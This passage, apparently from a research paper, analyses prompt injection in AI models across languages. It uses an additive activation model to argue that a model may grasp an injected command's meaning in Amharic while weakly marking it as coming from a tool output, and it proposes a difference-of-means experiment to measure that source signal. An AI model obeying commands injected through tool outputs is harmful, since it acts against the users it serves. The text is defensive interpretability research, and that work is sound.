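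Source is a separate matter, and a representation of meaning alone cannot supply it. As a simplification, suppose that a model's activations for a command are a sum:

$$h = m + \ell + s + i$$

Here $m$ depends on the meaning, $\ell$ on the language, $s$ on the source, and $i$ on the particular combination of language and source. For the same command in the same language, the difference between a tool output and a user message is:

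$$h_{\text{tool}} - h_{\text{user}} = (s_{\text{tool}} - s_{\text{user}}) + (i_{\text{tool}} - i_{\text{user}})$$

Meaning and language cancel out. If $i$ is always zero, the mark of the source is equally strong in every language. Otherwise, it could be strong in English and weak in Amharic, even in a model that represents the meaning of the two texts identically. We therefore can't infer anything about $i$ from evidence that $m$ is shared between languages.

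An attacker would benefit if a model represented a command's meaning in the same way across languages but not its source. The model would understand the command in any language but would separate it from the user's instructions only in some. Dong and colleagues' results are compatible with this possibility, because their probe could transfer to Chinese by detecting that a command doesn't fit the task, without any information about who gave it.

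A method from research on refusal could measure how strongly a model's activations distinguish commands in user messages from commands in tool outputs. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) subtracts a model's average activations for safe English prompts from those for harmful ones, and compares the resulting direction with the way harmful prompts in other languages shift the activations. For injection, researchers could put the same harmless commands in user messages and in tool outputs, at the same point in the conversation, and subtract the average activations for one from those for the other in each language. If the difference in Amharic pointed the same way as in English but was much smaller, the model would have a weaker signal of the command's source in Amharic. If it was the same size and the model still obeyed more injected commands in Amharic, the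 weakness would lie in how the model uses the signal.
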